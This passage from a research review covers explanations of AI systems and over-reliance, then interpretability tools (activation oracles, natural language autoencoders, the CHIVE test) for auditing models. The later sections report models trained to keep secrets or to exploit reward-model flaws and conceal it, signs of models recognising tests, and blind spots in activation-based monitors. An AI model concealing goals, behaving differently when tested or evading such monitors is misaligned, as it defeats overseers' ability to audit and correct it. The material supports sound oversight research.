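Participants in both groups beat the model, but none of the differences between the groups was significant. Beating the model doesn't prove that they understood it, because they could have relied on common sense about cycling in bad weather. Both groups received help, so it isn't clear whether either kind made a difference.

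Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result of this preliminary study, but 42 people are too few to be sure. Going by their published figures, the assistant could plausibly have lowered scores on the questions about how the model works by as much as 9 percentage points or raised them by as much as 15. They also report that participants made only modest use of the help available. They plan a larger study with a group that gets no assistance.

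### Why the results differ

These studies varied the explainer, the alternative and the outcome all at once:

| Study | People | Comparison | What users reported | What tests found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and colleagues | 166 | Prose or highlighted words | Strong preference for prose | Not tested |
| Manderlier and colleagues | 326 | Three kinds of prose or none | Liked all three | Film ratings unchanged |
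| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | 120 | Human expert or reading alone | Better understanding | Better choice of classifier |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 60 | EMCEE, LLaVA or reading alone | Better understanding, most with EMCEE | Better choice of classifier, most with EMCEE |
| Mindlin and colleagues | 107 | Clickable questions or a report | No difference | Better predictions of the model |
| He and colleagues | 306 | Dashboard, three chats or no explanation | Little difference between dashboard and chats | Accuracy unchanged, more over-reliance |
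| Kruschel and colleagues | 42 | Chat or written guidance | Not reported | No difference |

Conversation did best against weak alternatives. In the two classifier studies, people who read alone couldn't find out anything that wasn't on the page. Many of the questions people asked in conversation were basic, such as what a deep learning model is or what the colours in a heat map mean. Good written guidance could answer most of these, and when Kruschel and colleagues provided some, the advantage of conversation disappeared. So part of the benefit may come from getting an answer at all, in conversation or not. Similarly, TalkToModel's advantage over a dashboard was mainly that it made answers easier to find.

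The choice of outcome matters just as much. Users improved most clearly at reading an explanation or predicting the model, where people do well by absorbing what the explainer tells them. In the loan study, simply believing the explainer would have led participants to accept the AI's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Self-reports are a poor substitute for either kind of test. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which stated trust in an AI system explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on it.

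People also need a way to notice when the model is wrong. Participants in the bike study received a warning, saw the true answers during practice, and worked with a model that had some obviously implausible patterns. Participants in the loan study had only a tutorial and a practice example before they started, and their main evidence about each prediction was an explanation of why the AI had made it. The better results in the bike study may have come more from the feedback than from the explanations.

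Low use of the assistant may be one reason the bike study found no difference. But it can't explain the loan study's results. The language model agent's users spent 62 minutes on that study, nearly twice as long as the dashboard's users, and were still the most likely to give up a correct decision.

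## When do explanations confuse or mislead?

Misleading explanations are a more serious problem than confusing ones, because people who have been misled don't know it and may well act on the explanation. People who are confused usually know it, and can ignore the explanation or get help.

### Too much information, or the wrong kind

A technical chart can be hard to use even when a language model describes it. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that shows how a language model processed a prompt. A heatmap shows how strongly each word of the input influenced each word of the output. A three-dimensional plot shows which kinds of task the prompt most resembles inside the model, such as translation or naming capital cities. A graph traces the flow of information through the model's layers. A second AI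 model describes each chart in prose.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most of them novice or intermediate users of language models, spent about an hour with ELIA and rated it on five-point scales. The heatmap got a median of 3 for ease of use, the lowest score in the study, while the plot got a 5 for clarity. In interviews, students seemed overwhelmed by how much the main graph showed at once, but they still rated its page higher than the heatmap's. The graph traces a model's internal features, which is much more complicated than the attribution shown in the heatmap, so the heatmap's problem was probably its presentation, which leaves readers to find the important cells in a large grid.

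The students still did very well on three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right and the most experienced students got 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped novices catch up, but the questions were too easy to reveal much of a gap. No group used the charts without the prose, and students often relied on the person running the session for context.

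*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations took more time to use and were less satisfying. Repeating variables and including more separate ideas had the same effects.

People may also want information that an explanation doesn't contain. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, nine people with no training in machine learning looked at a credit application that a model had scored 31. They saw a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if only one feature changed. For each explanation, they had to say which three features mattered most, whether a particular feature had counted for or against the applicant, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what would bring the score up to 50. No single explanation contained enough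 information to answer all four questions.

Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but they rarely noticed when it didn't contain the answer. Instead, they worked one out by guessing how the explanation worked. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original score. All nine tried to judge a feature's importance from its curve. Four thought the SHAP values showed which way to change a feature, and one of them reasoned that any feature with a negative contribution must be too low. By that reasoning, the refused applicant in the loan example should have asked for more than £10,000, because the loan size lowered the score by 0.05.

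Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, although together they contained the answer to every question. Participants tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive. They took another explanation as confirmation if it seemed to agree, and ignored it or were puzzled if it seemed to conflict. One person couldn't see why the ranking of features for the whole model differed from the ranking for a single applicant, though both can be correct. A chatbot that gave the right explanation for each question often failed to correct the original mistake, but a later version that pointed out the mistake did better in a test with 316 people.

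The interviews may exaggerate how readily people guess, because the researchers told participants to answer using only the explanation. That instruction suggests that the explanation contains the answer.

A slightly fuller explanation can sometimes spare users from guessing. An ordinary counterfactual gives a single value, such as two years of repayments, and leaves the user to guess about other values, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as two years or more. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared both kinds with feature importance scores and with no explanation. Only interval counterfactuals significantly improved both understanding of the model and "demonstrated trust" in it compared with no explanation.

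### Thinking that one understands

People overestimate their understanding of many things besides AI. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower than they had at the start. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

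Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted this procedure to SHAP. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform. A model made of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, and a table coloured each feature according to its SHAP value. One group of 107 people took part online by themselves, and another 40 did so on a video call with a moderator. They rated their understanding of the model after each stage, again from 1 to 7:

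| Stage | Online group | Moderated group |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Skipped this stage |
| Explored the SHAP explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Wrote down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answered eight questions about what the model would predict | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Saw how many they got right | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group got an average of 2.66 questions right and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. By the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group had lowered their ratings. Writing an explanation was enough to make the moderated group less confident, as it had been with zips. The online group spent less time on the tasks and stayed confident until they saw their results.

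Most of this overconfidence was present before people saw the SHAP explanations. After five minutes with a table of unexplained predictions, the online group's average rating was already above 4, the level at which someone thought they understood the relative importance of the features. The SHAP explanations raised that average by 0.42. They may also have improved people's real understanding, since everyone who answered the prediction questions had already seen them and there was no comparison group.

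Rozenblit and Keil suggest four causes of the illusion: people overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen, mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together, have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include, and get little practice in giving one. Chromik and colleagues expected the first two to matter most with SHAP. The refused applicant, for example, might remember that income added 0.05 without realising that its effect depends on credit history.

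Fluent prose may strengthen the illusion, though this is mostly an argument so far. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a language model's fluency and confident tone make an issue feel clear already, so people are less likely to check elsewhere. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people can mistake what they could easily get from an AI system for what they know, or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust the source. The closest experiment, by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, had 301 participants. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that in this experiment, longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That finding is about length, and long explanations aren't necessarily fluent.

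Users can also feel they understand a poor explanation as well as a good one. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants used explanations of an AI agent's behaviour to identify its goal. They found two of the explanation methods about equally easy to use and understand, but were around 20 percentage points more accurate with one than with the other.

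Overconfidence can lead people to rely on AI too little as well as too much. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. A loan officer who wrongly believes they understand the model could therefore accept its bad advice or reject its good advice.

### Reasons as persuasion

An explanation that gives reasons for an answer is also an argument for it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI system's decisions, including wrong ones.

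Explanations may mislead experts too. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, had six radiologists assess 36 lung nodules with help from a model that was wrong about half of them. Its explanations scored features that radiologists use, such as roundness, and sometimes included example images. With both scores and images, the radiologists did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. They also tended to be more confident in a wrong prediction when it came with more explanation. The sample was tiny. The radiologists also had only a flat image of each nodule and no patient history, which may have made them easier to sway.

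Two experiments from May 2026 tested explanations written by language models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. Its 320 participants each made 20 decisions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether a person earned more than a certain amount. For each decision, they saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation from GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants found out whether they had been right.

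Marusich and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often when they had explanations, but only neutral explanations made a significant difference compared with the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive explanations, some of which used exaggerated and manipulative language, slowed people down and had no clear effect on how often they followed the AI, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. Giving any reasons seemed to matter more than pushy wording. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the team had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately.

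People followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the increase came from cases where the AI's prediction was wrong. About 23% of people given explanations in the two persuasive styles were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw only the prediction and 31% of those given neutral explanations, though this difference was not significant.

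In the other experiment, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured

false trust = wrong answers that people accept / all answers that people accept

In one study, high school graduates each received eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but simple enough that they could follow an explanation. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

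There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, one also saw R1's chain of thought, and one saw a summary of it. The last two saw explanations that another model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
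| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations were persuasive but not informative. The table only partly supports this. People with one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but only about four more in every hundred, and their acceptance of right answers rose by more. False trust was highest with no explanation, which the researchers attribute to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer.

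Two-sided explanations had the best results, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the 11-percentage-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations could be due to chance.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, although a different model had written them after R1 had answered. They found R1's own chain of thought, generated before it answered, helpful only 57% of the time. When they found the chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most answers that followed an unhelpful chain of thought were wrong, so being confused by it was a useful warning. With two-sided explanations, participants judged more accurately when they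 found the explanation helpful (64%) than when they didn't (51%).

### When checking is worth the effort

It would be easy to conclude that explanations always make over-reliance worse. The main reply comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose whether to check an AI system's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. Put roughly, checking is worthwhile when

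chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake > effort of checking

An explanation gives people no new reason to check if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task alone. People should check more often and catch more mistakes when an explanation makes checking much easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

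The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50) but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") took more work to follow. They led to more over-reliance than highlighting did and were no better than giving no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.

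People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them $0.50 rather than $0.01. In the final study, participants could choose between 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and a smaller reward for a maze with one. They were willing to give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. This measures how much people value an explanation separately from whether they over-rely on the AI. Without such a measure, one could explain almost any result by deciding afterwards that checking must have been easy or hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account also made at least one wrong prediction, that highlighting would help in medium mazes.

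Mazes suit the argument unusually well because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, however the AI found the path. Most explanations from a credit model or a diagnostic system don't prove that the output is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily show users whether a prediction is right. Even when evidence is available, looking at it takes effort, and Sun notes that few people inspect the sources that AI search tools link to.

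Neither of the May 2026 experiments varied how much effort checking took, but their results partly fit the account. In one, participants couldn't tell from GPT-4o's reasons whether a student had passed, and in the other, Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that people couldn't check. The account correctly implies that ordinary explanations would do little to reduce over-reliance in either experiment.

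Explanations sometimes make matters worse. They increased over-reliance in He and colleagues' loan study, and Marusich and colleagues' neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often. Written directions through a maze, by contrast, were too laborious to be much use but did no harm.

This is probably because plausible explanations make people think the AI is less likely to be wrong. They then have less reason to check its answers, unless the explanations also make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this effect, because they tried to keep trust out of their experiments by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and giving no information about its accuracy. Their results do refute the claim that explanations *always* increase over-reliance, but only for explanations that make mistakes easy to spot.

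### Conditions for help and harm

The evidence for these conditions varies a good deal in quality:

| Condition | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The task is hard and the explanation makes mistakes easy to see | Less over-reliance | Experiment, but only with mazes |
| Users gain more from a correct answer | Less over-reliance | Experiment, but only with mazes |
| The explanation includes arguments against the answer | Users accept fewer wrong answers | One small experiment, possibly chance |
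| The explanation gives plausible reasons that users can't check | Users follow the AI more often, including when it is wrong | Experiments on the effect; the role of checking is inference |
| Users need information that the explanation doesn't contain | They guess without noticing | Interviews with nine people |
| Users get no test of their understanding | They overestimate it | Experiment; any effect on decisions is inference |
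| The wording is fluent and confident | Users overestimate their understanding further | Inference |

A loan officer can't check in advance whether an applicant will repay, but could check an entry such as "no credit history" by calling a credit bureau. An explanation that draws attention to a doubtful entry might therefore help the officer catch an error in the data. This too is inference, because none of these experiments included such errors.

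## Can an AI explain another by reading its internal activity?

An explanation based only on a model's output can miss anything the output leaves out. Some researchers have therefore built explainers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token of text, which can hold some of that missing information.

The users of these explanations are mostly researchers and auditors who want to know, for example, whether a model has a hidden goal or why it failed to follow an instruction. The tools have helped them find things that did not appear in the models' outputs. But in the broadest test so far, which covered ordinary behaviour, the same tools did not help predict what would change a model's answer.

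### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training in answering questions about the target's activations. Karvonen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. They run the target on a piece of text, such as a film review, and copy its activations at one layer for one or more tokens.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that has a placeholder for each activation and ends with a question, such as `Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?`
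3. While the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each copied activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. They train the oracle to give the right answer, which they already know from the text.

The addition in step 3 is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation, v is the copied one, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Multiplying by ‖h‖/‖v‖ makes the copied activation as long as the oracle's own, so activations of very different sizes can all go in without adjustment.

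The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. Researchers can generate any number of these prediction examples from ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets, which the oracles' training had not included. Other researchers had *fine-tuned* some of these models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to keep a word secret, like the model hiding the word "tree". The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best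 earlier method.

Methods that don't look inside the model can also work. One is to begin the user's next message with "The secret is" and let the model finish the sentence. The oracles matched or beat the best of these methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and using one requires knowing what to ask. A natural language autoencoder avoids both requirements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target: a verbaliser, which describes a single activation in a few short passages, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Both train to reduce

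error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild h from it. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to rebuild activations more accurately from those descriptions.

The researchers report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average activation)

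A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies need initial training, because a language model that receives an activation in place of a word at first writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbaliser thus begins by imitating another model's guesses about what activations contain.

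### Why good rebuilding doesn't guarantee a true description

The error formula doesn't require the description to be readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs without the starting descriptions, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstruction score rose. Starting from readable text and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from it seems to prevent this, although the writing still got worse as training went on. When the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

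The formula doesn't require the description to be true either. The verbaliser wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. A false detail like this can still help the reconstructor, because it points to the right country and period.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, then false claims unrelated to it. These differences were noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training. Training the verbaliser to rebuild activations therefore seems to favour true claims only weakly.

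A claim that the model was planning something is much harder to check than a claim about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer a plan that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers advise trusting broad themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, since these are more often true.

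Editing a description can change the model's output, which is some evidence that the description reflects what the model is doing. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the autoencoder's description mentioned rabbits before the model began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

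### What auditors have found

Anthropic used autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. This led the team to suspect that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

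In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The right answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which might look like deception. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this.

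Auditors also want to know whether a model treats a situation as a test, because it might behave better in tests than in real use. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder found signs of this in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never said it might be in a test. For comparison, the team examined 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. The autoencoder flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

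Nobody can observe directly whether the model had recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure fell when prompts seemed more realistic. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations, and the number of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all of them. The measure therefore seems useful for comparing evaluations, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

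Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted goal. Its training had included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. Further training had taught it to exploit those flaws and conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. Agents with an autoencoder could identify the underlying cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, they did not find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

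### Confident mistakes and blind spots

These tools rarely indicate when they are wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 questions for each. When prompted to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the oracles nearly always gave high ratings. One wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

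Repeating the question gives a better measure of confidence than the oracle's own claim. The researchers sampled twenty answers and used the share that agreed as the confidence score. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", an oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, but the agreement score was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

The oracles also had information that their free-text answers left out. Their accuracy was 22% to 43% in free text, but 53% to 65% when the researchers compared the probabilities the oracles assigned to the 20 possible words. Most of the wrong free-text answers, such as "secret" and "password", were not among those 20 words. An auditor looking for an unknown goal could not make this comparison, because they would have no list of candidates.

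Some concepts are much harder to read than others, with accuracy differing by a factor of around ten between secret words. Accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. One oracle was 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way through the target model, but 6% accurate with activations from halfway.

Autoencoders have similar gaps. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on a later layer of the Haiku model with the planted goal, its descriptions mentioned some of the model's specific biases but never reward models. In one test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the autoencoder detected awareness of being tested less often than Opus mentioned it. This is partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions for tokens next to an explicit mention didn't refer to a test. So when the descriptions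 don't mention a problem, an auditor can't conclude that there isn't one.

The question put to an oracle can also suggest an answer, as when an auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple wording changes shifted scores by about 10 percentage points. Torrielli and colleagues cite a separate test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

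An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### CHIVE: testing the tools on ordinary behaviour

Most of these successes involve planted secrets or selected case studies. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at odd behaviour that arises in normal use. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three of them on autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

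CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) is a four-stage system that finds unexpected behaviour and identifies which parts of the prompt cause it.

**Sampling.** The target responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. One prompt was a request to explain an animation script. The script contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than `max` and then adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, gave the range as 2 to 9.

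**Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a single response shows the behaviour. The question then stays fixed so that every later count measures the same thing. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of its 30 responses.

**Prompt edits.** An AI agent forms hypotheses about the cause and tests each one by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses. When it renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

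| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87% |
| Both renamed, to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed | 7% |
| Renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

To verify the agent's explanation, a language model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support it. Only investigations that score at least 8 go into the evaluation. The explanation in this case was that Gemma relied on the names `max` and `min`, which together suggest the limits of a range, instead of following the arithmetic.

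An explanation from CHIVE describes which inputs matter, not what happens inside the model. It could also miss other causes, so Karvonen and colleagues don't treat it as the truth. Instead, they base the answer key for their test of the tools on the measured effects of the edits.

They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, since the agent had thought them worth testing. For each claim, a second AI model read the conversation and the proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true.

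In some runs, this predictor had only the transcript. In others, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a *sparse autoencoder*. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of features, each with a short label. The tools could read Gemma's activations but not change anything, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

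The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
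| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got no better result when they allowed more calls and more tokens per call, or when they left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings. They also tried a second target, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and that didn't help either.

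### Why the tools didn't help

The predictor did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of how likely the edit was to matter.

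In another case, a user wanted to know what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video streaming site, but didn't name a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a famous name and that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the transcript, it had noticed that the name came from the default setting.

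Across all the claims, good and bad influences roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder tended to make the predictor predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

The autoencoder's descriptions mainly lacked the link between cause and effect. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search them for any explicit statement of the link in 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. It found one for only three claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

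Suppose a lender used a language model to assess loan applications. If an autoencoder's output mentioned a missing credit history at one token and a likely refusal at another, the loan officer still couldn't tell whether the missing history or the size of the loan caused the refusal.

The descriptions did contain vaguer hints. A judge that didn't know which claims were true found supporting hints for 47% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. But adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by just 0.001, so the predictor could apparently get the same information from the conversation.

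This also helps explain why the tools do well on planted behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves something in the activations that has no connection to the prompt. If a model is hiding the word "tree", an auditor can find it by looking for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation. With ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as the name `max`, which an auditor would expect to find in the activations anyway. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that success on planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

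Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend autoencoders mainly as a source of hypotheses to check by other means, a use the CHIVE test doesn't measure directly. Karvonen and colleagues examined it separately, using four case studies from the autoencoder paper, including the replies in Russian and the rigged tool. They described each behaviour without its cause and had two older Claude models propose five explanations. Both models included the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every behaviour. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Even so, it may be harder to tell which hypothesis is right than to come up with it.

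The CHIVE test covers only behaviour that someone can investigate by editing the prompt, and in those cases nobody needs a tool to predict the result. The tools would be most valuable where no such experiment is available, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Failure on the easier cases is evidence that the tools would also fail on the harder ones, but doesn't prove it. The information might also be in the activations but require better tools to extract, or it might be visible only in the model's parameters. CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data, but training on them gave models no detectable advantage in predicting their own behaviour over other models trained on the same data.

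### How far Anthropic trusts these tools

Anthropic is using such tools more despite these problems. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so auditors who read only its text may miss more.

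Some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models now rely on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Lindsey also wants interpretability to help investigate unwanted behaviour, including AI systems' cyber exploits against real people and systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its context led it to act. Autoencoders have given auditors useful leads on what a model was representing. The question about context resembles the one in the CHIVE test, where reading activations added nothing to reading the transcript. An investigator who can rerun the model would learn more by editing the prompt.

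## Can a model explain itself better than another model can?

The tools in the CHIVE test read a model's activations from outside. A model that explains its own answer might not need such a tool, because the information is already inside it. The *privileged access hypothesis* is that a model can use this information to explain itself more accurately than another model could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which you can feel directly but other people have to work out from what you say and do.

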